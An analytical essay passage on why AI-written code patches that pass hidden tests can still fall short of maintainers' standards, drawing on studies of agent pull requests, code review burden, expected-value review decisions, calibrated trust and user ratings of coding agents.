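Every patch had at least three of the five faults. Except for faults in core functionality, these were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR's researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. Both figures are rough guesses, because the researchers don't maintain these projects and worked by comparing each patch with the human one.

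Four passing patches are too few to estimate a merge rate. Maintainers in the 2026 study overlooked missing tests, whereas all four passing patches here had inadequate tests, which may partly explain why this result looks harsher. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards, and the model worked with basic tools. The study is most useful for its list of faults, which covers most of what reviewers ask for beyond correct behaviour.

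### The criteria one at a time

Readability doesn't affect whether code passes a test, because a computer runs a function called `x2` exactly as it runs one called `parcel_weight`. A linter can catch uneven spacing, unused variables and overlong lines. The best-known complexity measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent routes through a piece of code, so every added "if" raises it. Neither catches a misleading name or a roundabout method. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, calculated cyclomatic complexity for 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, some by people and some by coding agents (assistants that carry out a whole task and open the pull request themselves). About 85% of the file changes in both groups scored zero, so the measure gave no information about most of them.

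Reviewers ask about changes they can't follow. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code are about understanding it, compared with 17% of their comments on agent-written code. The agents' code may be clearer, or reviewers may see less point in asking questions about code a model wrote.

Fit with the project covers its conventions and its helper functions, the small functions that a project keeps so that nobody has to write the same thing twice. The tests give the same result whether a patch calls the helper or repeats its work. A linter can enforce a convention that somebody has turned into a rule, such as the order of imports. Duplication detectors find copied text, and many also find copies with renamed variables, but they tend to miss code that someone wrote afresh to do the same job. Huang and colleagues expect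 language models to produce mostly this last kind, so they tried a different measure. A code model turns each function into a list of numbers, $v(f)$, arranged so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. The redundancy score of a pull request is the closest match between any function it adds and any function already in the project:

$$\max_{f \,\in\, \text{new}} \; \max_{g \,\in\, \text{existing}} \cos\big(v(f), v(g)\big)$$

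The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. After removing functions that had only moved or changed names, the researchers found an average of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people across 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. The gap fits the idea that agents overlook existing code, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from a single project, a close match does not prove duplication, and a pull request that adds many functions has more chances of a high score.

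Review comments give more direct evidence. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, wrote a program to find comments that name something already in the project that the pull request did not touch. It found such references in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, excluding comments by bots. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." Coincidental matches would account for only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments. The program misses about two in five genuine references, and about one in five of its matches is wrong, which would put the true share nearer 9%. Such comments are more common in larger projects, for human and agent pull requests alike, so pointing contributors to existing code is a normal part of review that is still needed when agents write the code.

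A patch that fixes a bug and also reformats 30 files passes the tests as long as it breaks nothing they cover. Counting changed lines or files is a useful automatic check on size and scope, but it doesn't distinguish this patch from one that is large because the task requires it.

Documentation doesn't affect how code runs. A linter can require every function to have a description, but it won't catch a description that says the function returns a weight in grams when it actually returns kilograms.

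The accompanying tests are the ones the assistant writes, which the project will keep and run after every future change. Hidden tests grade the assistant's code, but its own tests usually don't count towards the score. Coverage tools report how many lines of code run during testing, so a test that runs every line scores 100% even if it checks none of the results. A stricter technique, mutation testing, adds small bugs to the code and counts how many the tests catch. It takes far more computing time and still doesn't show that the tests describe the behaviour people wanted.

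The last criterion, ease of later change, is the hardest to automate because it depends on changes nobody has requested yet. Measures of complexity and duplication approximate it. With the 25% threshold hard-coded in the tribe-recognition function, for instance, no test would have failed until somebody changed the figure in the settings file.

### Two patches that pass the same test

The following example is invented. A shop's codebase already contains a helper that tidies email addresses:

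```python
# text/clean.py
def normalise_email(address):
    return address.strip().lower()
```

The task is to write `same_customer`, which decides whether two addresses belong to the same person. The hidden test checks that "Ana@example.org " (with a capital letter and a trailing space) matches "ana@example.org". One assistant submits this:

```python
from text.clean import normalise_email

def same_customer(a, b):
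    return normalise_email(a) == normalise_email(b)
```

Another submits this:

```python
def same_customer(a, b):
    first = a.strip().lower()
    second = b.strip().lower()
    return first == second
```

Both patches pass the tests. A linter flags nothing in either, both have the lowest possible cyclomatic complexity, and the code repeated in the second is too short for most duplication detectors to flag. A reviewer who knows the project would probably write "Looks good" on the first patch and "We already have normalise_email in text/clean.py, please use it" on the second.

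The second comment matters some months later, when the shop decides that ana+news@example.org is the same customer as ana@example.org. A developer adds a line to `normalise_email`. The first version of `same_customer` now handles the new rule but the second doesn't, and the original test still passes on both. Somebody has to notice the wrong matches, find the forgotten copy and fix it.

One of METR's 15 patches has the same fault, along with others. The task was to cut text by grapheme clusters, which are what a reader sees as single characters, even if the computer stores several codes for one, as with a family emoji. The stdlib project already had a function for counting them, `numGraphemeClusters`, and the human developer used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a new function to list all the cluster boundaries, then counted those. It also added input checks that METR considered redundant. Its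 patch passed all 26 tests, and METR's researchers judged the two versions functionally identical. They estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes, including adding the missing tests and documentation.

Huang and colleagues found that reviewers expressed more neutral or positive emotions toward agents' pull requests than toward human ones, and they concluded that plausible-looking code hides its redundancy from reviewers. Their data don't really establish this, since the reviewers may simply have been polite. The emotion scores come from all 3,858 pull requests, but the redundancy scores come from one project, and they don't report whether the most redundant pull requests drew fewer complaints.

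### Why agents' pull requests go unmerged

In live projects, many pull requests fail for reasons that have little to do with how the code is written. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, from a dataset released in November 2025. Projects merged 71.5% of them. That average is high largely because of OpenAI's Codex, which opened about two thirds of the pull requests and had 82.6% of its own merged. Projects merged about 51% of those from the other four agents combined (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

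Unmerged pull requests tend to be larger and to fail more of the project's automated checks, though the two groups overlap heavily. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one changes more lines in about 58% of pairs, touches more files in 55% and has more failed checks in 62% (counting ties as half). In a regression that includes all these measures, each extra failed check is associated with 15% lower odds of merging, and each extra thousand lines with about 0.3% lower odds. The paper's text gives 1% lower odds per line, which doesn't match the regression coefficient.

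Ehsani and colleagues selected 600 rejected pull requests, read the 562 that were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason for rejection.

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful response from a person | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed automated checks | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature or excessive change | 24 | 4% |
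| Other, such as licensing problems or the wrong branch | 35 | 6% |

One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Another closed a pull request because a different one already contained all the same changes. Hidden-test benchmarks can't reproduce most of these cases. The projects wanted every problem in SWE-bench solved, so no patch fails there because the change was unwanted or had already been made.

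*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 unmerged bug fixes from the same dataset and found a similar mix of reasons. Another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of cases, and tests had failed in 18.1%. Incorrect or incomplete fixes made up 15.3%, a higher share than in the previous study, perhaps because it is easier to show that a bug fix is wrong than to show that a new feature is.

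Neither study has a category for unreadable code, missing documentation or failure to use an existing helper function. Such faults may be behind some of the pull requests closed without explanation, and recording only one main reason per pull request would hide them in others. Maintainers also probably treat these faults as things to fix, and reject work outright when it is broken or nobody needs it.

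### What reviewers write

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, had a language model sort about 19,000 review comments on 3,162 agent pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, at 38.5%, was functionality and logic, which tests address at least in part. Four themes that behavioural tests don't cover made up nearly half of the comments: restructuring and removing redundant code (14%), documentation (11.4%), style and formatting (10.3%), and requests to undo something (10%). Comments about testing made up a little over 5%.

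The comparison between merged and rejected pull requests supports the idea that quality faults usually lead to repairs. Documentation accounted for 13.0% of the comments on merged pull requests and 10.1% on rejected ones, and style accounted for 10.6% and 8.9%. Comments about tests were less common on merged pull requests (5.4%) than on rejected ones (6.5%). Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers spend time on documentation and style once they think the core of a change is sound. The differences are small, and one or two could be due to chance, since there were 12 themes and no correction for multiple comparisons. The model's labels agreed with a human annotator's on 79% of a sample.

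It's also unclear how many of these comments came from people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared human and agent pull requests in the same projects and found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the agents' pull requests. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments by bots, so their themes may partly reflect what reviewing software is good at finding. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that 90.6% of the pull requests it covered had no comments at all. The recorded comments therefore help show what reviewers ask for when they request something, but they are poor evidence of how often a fault decides the outcome.

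### Would written instructions be enough?

Reviewers may reject some code because of personal taste or an unwritten rule, and it seems unfair to count those rejections against the AI. If a project wants new tests in a particular folder, for example, someone could tell the AI. Many projects now give such instructions in a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start. More than 60,000 public code repositories have one.

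Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help coding agents. They gave four agents, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. The developers' files raised the average pass rate by 2.4% and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither change was statistically significant. The agents explored and tested more when they had a context file, which raised the cost of running them by more than 20%.

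This is weak evidence against the idea, because the study measured the pass rate on hidden tests, and the researchers had deliberately rewritten tests that were tied to the details of the original solution, so an agent would have scored no better for following every convention in the file. The more relevant finding is that the agents did follow the instructions, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for conventions that an agent couldn't guess. It is less clear whether maintainers then merge more of the code. Farrag, summarising work by Arabat and Sayagh, reports that adding a context file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

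Instructions also don't always work. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run any linting steps the project had, but 11 of the 15 patches still contained linting, formatting or type errors. Newer models are probably more reliable at this, and a project can run the linter automatically and send the errors back to the model.

Programmers' personal preferences are harder to test. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) used 206 recorded sessions between 13 developers and their coding agents. A language model wrote down each developer's apparent preferences based on most of their sessions. The researchers then replayed the remaining sessions with a simulated programmer, and another model graded the results out of 100. In the main comparison, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting.

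| Instructions given to the agent | Average score | Sessions with a follow-up request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own preferences | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's preferences | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| Guidance pooled from all 13 developers | 68.4 | 30.0% |

A developer's own preferences helped no more than a stranger's, and only the pooled guidance led to significantly higher scores than no instructions. This suggests that much of the useful guidance is common to most programmers rather than a matter of personal taste. The exception was tasks where the developer had at least six related earlier sessions. On those, the personal file raised scores by about 10 points over no file, but that comparison covers only 12 tasks.

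The study is a weak test of unspoken preferences, though, because the simulated programmer asked only for things that the real developer had mentioned in the original session.

Written rules seem best suited to conventions that apply throughout a project, such as where tests go or how to word an error message. They are less suited to helper functions. Of the comments in which Farrag found a reference to existing code, 58% named a particular function, class or other defined item, and stdlib has about 8 million lines of code. Programmers can use a context file to tell the agent to look for an existing function before writing a new one, but the file can't usefully list every function, so the agent still has to find the right one.

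## How do review burden and trust change the decision?

Two programmers can agree about every fault in a patch and still disagree about whether to accept it. One may know that part of the codebase and finish reading in ten minutes, while the other needs an afternoon. A missed bug may do much more harm in one project than in another. They may also disagree about how often the assistant gets things right.

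### When is a patch worth reviewing?

A simple expected-value rule brings these differences together. Measure everything in minutes of working time. Let $p$ be the chance that a patch which passed the tests is correct, $B$ the benefit of a correct patch, and $C$ the cost of reviewing it. Let $L$ be the loss from accepting a faulty patch, and $d$ the chance that a review catches a fault if there is one. The programmer should review the patch, and accept it if she finds nothing wrong, when

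$$pB > C + (1-p)(1-d)L.$$

The last term is the expected loss from an undetected fault, which occurs only if the patch is faulty and the review misses it. The rule assumes that a review never rejects a correct patch, and that a faulty patch is worth nothing once she catches the fault, although in practice she might repair it. "Correct" here means fit to keep, so a correct patch must also meet the criteria that tests leave out. The rule applies before she starts reading. Once she has finished, she has already spent the review time, so it should no longer affect her decision.

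In this example, which uses invented numbers, two patches pass all their tests. The 20-line patch would take an hour to write by hand, and the 600-line patch would take four hours. A newcomer to the codebase and a colleague who wrote much of its code each consider the longer patch.

| Minutes, except percentages | 20 lines | 600 lines, newcomer | 600 lines, colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the patch is correct, $p$ | 90% | 70% | 70% |
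| Benefit if correct, $B$ | 60 | 240 | 240 |
| Review cost, $C$ | 5 | 120 | 45 |
| Loss from a missed fault, $L$ | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that review catches a fault, $d$ | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Expected benefit, $pB$ | 54 | 168 | 168 |
| Expected loss, $(1-p)(1-d)L$ | 6 | 90 | 54 |
| Expected benefit minus both costs | +43 | −42 | +69 |

The newcomer should refuse the 600-line patch and the colleague should take it on, although they are looking at the same code and agree about its chance of being correct. Solving the rule for $p$ gives the lowest chance of correctness at which a review pays:

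$$p^* = \frac{C + (1-d)L}{B + (1-d)L}.$$

This is 78% for the newcomer and about 54% for both the colleague and the 20-line patch. The patch easily exceeds that figure.

She could also accept the patch unread, which is worth $pB - (1-p)L$. Reading it first is better only if $C < (1-p)dL$, meaning that the review takes less time than it is expected to save. The 20-line patch meets this condition, since five minutes of reading prevents an expected loss of 24 minutes. For the newcomer, two hours of reading would prevent an expected loss of only 90 minutes. She would lose 12 minutes on average by accepting the patch unread, so refusing it is still the best choice.

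Mozannar, Bansal and Microsoft colleagues worked out an earlier version of this rule for GitHub Copilot, which at the time showed suggestions as grey text while a programmer typed. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), they asked when a suggestion saves time. Suppose checking it takes $V$ seconds, waiting for it takes $\tau$, writing the code by hand takes $W$ and editing an accepted suggestion takes $E$. If the programmer accepts with probability $P$, the expected time with the suggestion is $V + \tau + PE + (1-P)W$, compared with $W$ without it. The suggestion therefore saves time only if

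$$P > \frac{V + \tau}{W - E}.$$

If a programmer waits one second for a suggestion, takes ten seconds to check it and 15 seconds to edit it after accepting, and would otherwise need a minute to write the code, Copilot should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 24%. This calculation counts only the time spent coding, not the later consequences of a missed fault.

The rule is hard to apply because its terms are hard to estimate. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from the code and the suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation in that time. They had more success predicting acceptance. On records from 535 programmers, their method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which the programmers had rejected.

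Acceptance also depended on what the programmer was doing at the time. In a smaller dataset of 21 programmers, a model given only the code and the suggestion predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time. Adding the programmer's activity at that moment, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about other code, raised this to 84%. Some of that gain may come from how the activities were defined, because one of them was accepting a suggestion without fully checking it. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, which suggests that the same person might accept a suggestion at one moment and ignore it a minute later.

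### How long does checking take?

The activity labels came from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The 21 programmers each spent about 12 minutes on a coding task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took about a third.

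Measuring only the time before a programmer accepts a suggestion leaves out much of the time spent checking it. Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to read it later, perhaps to see it with normal code colouring or to see the lines that came next. These suggestions were on screen for an average of 3.25 seconds before acceptance, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when the later checking was included. Even when participants had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it immediately afterwards in 19% of cases.

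These are short exercises with a 2022 autocomplete tool. METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured how AI affected developers' ordinary work. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a virtual coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

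The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Checking the AI's output accounted for part of the slowdown. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output, and about 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, so they spent some of their reviewing time on code they then threw away. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on an attempt with AI before going back to writing the code by hand. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so the extra time was about 16% of the total on those tasks. That is more than the 9% spent on checking, so checking probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Becker and colleagues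 also point to the size of the projects and to undocumented knowledge that the developers had and the AI lacked.

The difference between the earlier 22.4% for Copilot and METR's 9% doesn't show that checking became quicker. The Copilot figure includes time spent thinking about each suggestion during a short exercise, while METR's developers worked on much longer tasks that also involved testing, debugging and looking things up. METR's figures also cover only the time of the person who wrote the patch, not the time anyone else spent reviewing the pull request.

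METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and in February METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where people expected AI to help most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard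 to report how long each task had taken.

The first trial had some of this problem too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown is good evidence about experienced developers on familiar projects in early 2025, for the tasks they were willing to submit, but it isn't a sound estimate for today's tools.

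### What happens when a company writes more code than it can review?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

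| Share of pull requests | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before, even though the percentage that received comments from people fell. Comments on 21% of 3.1 times as many pull requests amount to about 1.7 times as many commented pull requests, and there were 1.5 times as many reviewers. When He and colleagues measured this directly, they found that the typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed limit on careful reviewing, and the extra code went to silent approvals and AI reviewers.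 By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and had nothing to add, perhaps because the AI tool had already raised the obvious points. The company's records show little sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But these measures can't detect working code that is hard to maintain, or faults that nobody has noticed yet.

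The company labelled pull requests it attributed to AI, so the researchers could compare them with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, whereas AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds in a study of 278,790 review conversations summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Comparing pull requests by the same author may explain the difference, because it removes the effect of some people both using more AI and needing more revisions. The comparison still can't show that AI caused the delay, because the company decided which pull requests got the label, and those may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

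Programmers also spend time on the review of their own changes. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work by the author between sending a typical change for review and submitting it. But the author gets most of the saving from AI, while the reviewer does the extra reading and may later have to deal with the faults. The expected-value rule treats these gains and losses as if they all fell to one person, so an author and a reviewer who each apply it to their own time can easily reach opposite decisions.

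He and colleagues studied one company that had many new repositories and no limit on AI spending, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. Bhati also describes some evidence of a similar bottleneck elsewhere. In research on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, autonomous agents increased commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Possible reasons for the gap include review, testing, coordination and a limited need for new releases.

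### Trust that matches the code

The chance of correctness in the rule is something the programmer has to estimate. Her trust is calibrated if her estimates match how often the code turns out to be correct. Of all the patches to which she gives a 70% chance, about 70% should be correct, and the same should hold for any other estimate $q$:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{her estimate is } q) = q.$$

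Calibrated trust depends on how good the assistant is at the task. A programmer might reasonably trust an assistant to write a date-formatting function but distrust it with a database migration.

Suppose the newcomer thinks the 600-line patch has an 85% chance of being correct, when the true chance is 70%. She estimates that reviewing it would gain her 39 minutes and accepting it unread would gain her 114, so she accepts it unread. Over many such patches, this over-trust loses her an average of 12 minutes on each. Now suppose her colleague thinks the chance is only 50%. He expects a review to lose him 15 minutes, so he doesn't review the patch, though a review would have gained him 69 minutes on average. This is under-trust, and he may never discover his mistake because he never finds out whether the patch was correct.

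METR's maintainer study suggests that when a 2025 model's patch passed the tests, the odds that it was ready to merge were roughly even. A programmer would have trusted those models too much by treating a pass as near-proof, or too little by expecting almost no patches to be ready. The odds might be much better with a current model and easier tasks.

To detect either failure in an individual, researchers must record what the person accepts and independently check whether the code was correct. Most of the evidence covers only what people accept. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted without fully checking, compared with 18% of those they had already checked. This is consistent with people accepting code that needed repair, but many participants planned to read the code afterwards and did, so they had postponed the check rather than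 trusted the code too much.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. METR's developers turned down more than half of the AI's suggestions, and nobody determined how many of the rejected ones were sound. The reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human one, even when both had passed the automated checks. Their reluctance was sensible if AI-written code that passes is more often faulty than human code that passes, and under-trust if the two are equally good.

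METR's productivity trial compared developers' beliefs with a measured result, although the beliefs were about speed. The developers knew their projects and forecast task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Yet they wrongly believed that AI made them faster, and hours of using the tool evidently hadn't corrected the mistake, since they still believed it after finishing the work. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from.

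### What developers say and what the records show

Three quarters of the developers in METR's 2025 trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. All of the developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey on code review in which 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. In the same survey, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft review comments that they then handled themselves, and between 13% and 23% let it produce comments autonomously.

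The 89% refers to checking an AI reviewer's comments, which is a much smaller job than checking the code. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily, but heavy use doesn't necessarily mean high trust, because a developer can still check everything the tool produces.

Records of actual reviews suggest less scrutiny than the surveys do. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests written by people together with AI and found that most closed without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors who had written little of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the opposite for pull requests written by people alone. A careful project would probably look harder at a stranger's code, so this could be a sign of over-trust. It could also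 mean that outsiders use AI mostly for small, safe changes. And a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without leaving an explicit review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows that the method of counting can change whether code written with AI appears to get less review. It covers repositories from 224 organisations working on AI and counts a pull request as reviewed if somebody other than its author submitted a formal review. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI met this standard. The rate for those with traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. When the researchers weighted the results by contributor, the gap disappeared. This suggests that a few very active contributors, whose work gets less review, accounted for most of the gap, and that the average contributor's code was reviewed about as often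 with or without AI.

The surveys and the repositories cover different people, so the contrast between them doesn't show that anyone answered the surveys falsely. A developer may well read every line the assistant writes in her own editor and then approve a colleague's pull request after a glance. Measuring the difference properly would require a study that surveyed developers and recorded their reviews.

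### Why a maintainer might refuse good code

So far the rule has treated each patch separately and assumed that the reviewer has time for every worthwhile review. A reviewer with a full queue has to choose between patches. In the invented example, the colleague gains an average of 69 minutes from spending 45 on the 600-line patch. If nine patches like the 20-line one are also waiting, he could review them all in the same 45 minutes and gain 387 minutes. He should therefore skip the large patch, even though it passes the tests and is worth reviewing on its own. This helps explain why maintainers ask contributors to split up their work, and why so many of the agents' pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined had closed without a meaningful response.

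To deal with its review queue, the company that He and colleagues studied began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval toward the end of the period. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review, and setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Bhati similarly proposes matching the checks to the risk, so that a documentation fix needs much less checking than a change to a critical system. Matching checks to risk follows from the condition for reading a patch before accepting it, $C < (1-p)dL$. If a mistake would do almost no harm, even a short review may not be worthwhile.

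Open-source projects can also ban AI-written contributions. A ban saves the time reviewers would spend on these patches, but the project also loses the good ones. It makes most sense for a project with few reviewers and many unfamiliar contributors, because the maintainers have little basis for judging how likely a patch is to be correct. That situation seems to be common. According to *On Autopilot?*, 67.5% of the pull requests written with AI came from people who did not own any of the code, and few projects had guidelines for AI agents.

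A ban is also hard to enforce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, and treats this as a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. A ban therefore relies on contributors to disclose their AI use, and the careful ones are probably the most likely to do so. Limiting the size of pull requests, or how many a new contributor can have open at once, reduces the review load without requiring anyone to work out whether AI wrote the code.

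## Do programmers prefer the models that score higher on tests?

Programmers choose between models as well as between patches, and the scores that companies publish for models come mostly from tests. Tests leave a lot out, but higher scores could still predict which models programmers prefer if models differed little in the qualities that tests don't measure. To check this, researchers have to assign models to programmers at random and compare the programmers' reactions with the models' scores.

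Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) did this in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people use through a website. Several of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands. The study covers more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users, who were doing their own work, most often fixing bugs or writing programs from scratch.

### Ratings from one session in twenty

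The platform randomly assigned each new conversation one of two versions of the agent, and kept that version if the user returned to it later. One experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. Another compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. Two more experiments kept the model the same and changed how the agent planned or managed its memory.

Each time the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. A session's score is the average of its ratings. Users rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and gave them 4.07 stars on average.

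With so few ratings, a real difference between two models can easily disappear in the noise. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the rating of a session from what happened in it, and used its predictions for the sessions that nobody rated. They call the whole procedure PULSE. It adapts a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the average rating for one version of the agent as

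$$\hat\mu = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\big(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\big).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}$ is the average of the real ratings, and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average predictions for the unrated and rated sessions. The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the predictions, and the procedure makes it larger the better they track the real ratings.

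Suppose that the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, the predictions for those sessions average 4.3, and the predictions for the unrated sessions average 4.2. The predictions for the rated sessions are 0.2 stars too high on average. If those for the unrated sessions are too high by the same amount, the error cancels when one predicted average is subtracted from the other, and the unrated sessions look 0.1 stars worse than the rated ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for all sessions is $4.1 - 0.1 = 4.0$.

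The cancellation works only if the rated sessions resemble the unrated ones. They mostly did on the features that Chen and colleagues checked, except that people who left ratings sent more messages. A randomly chosen rated session had more user messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. If users who left no rating were unhappy in some way that the features don't capture, the correction can't account for it.

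The table gives the differences in satisfaction, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change to the agent | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |
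| Changing when the agent condenses its memory | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) |

The paper's text gives slightly larger figures, 5.86% and 7.83%, for the two model comparisons. If the percentages are relative to an average rating of about four stars, users rated GPT-5 roughly 0.3 stars lower than Claude Sonnet 4.

The predictions made the intervals almost 40% narrower on average, a suspiciously large reduction. In theory, predictions that have a correlation of $\rho$ with the real ratings can shrink an interval to no less than $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its width. The prediction model's correlation with ratings it had not seen was 0.29, which allows a reduction of about 4%. The first row of the table shows a reduction of 61%, which would require a correlation of about 0.92.

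Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between experiments to how well the predictions fit each one. Another possible explanation is that the prediction model had been trained on some of the same ratings and had partly memorised them, which would make the intervals too narrow. A simpler prediction model that is much less prone to memorising narrowed the intervals by only 3% to 6%. Of the four results, only the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 is significant from the real ratings alone, without the predictions.

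### Seven kinds of work, seven benchmarks

Chen and colleagues then sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of work and matched each kind with a benchmark, such as SWE-bench for fixing issues in a codebase. Most of the seven benchmarks run tests on code, but the one for research tasks checks answers to questions. In the table, a positive number means the newer model did better, either in users' ratings or on the benchmark.

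| Kind of work | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: users | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: users | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Fixing failed automated checks | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
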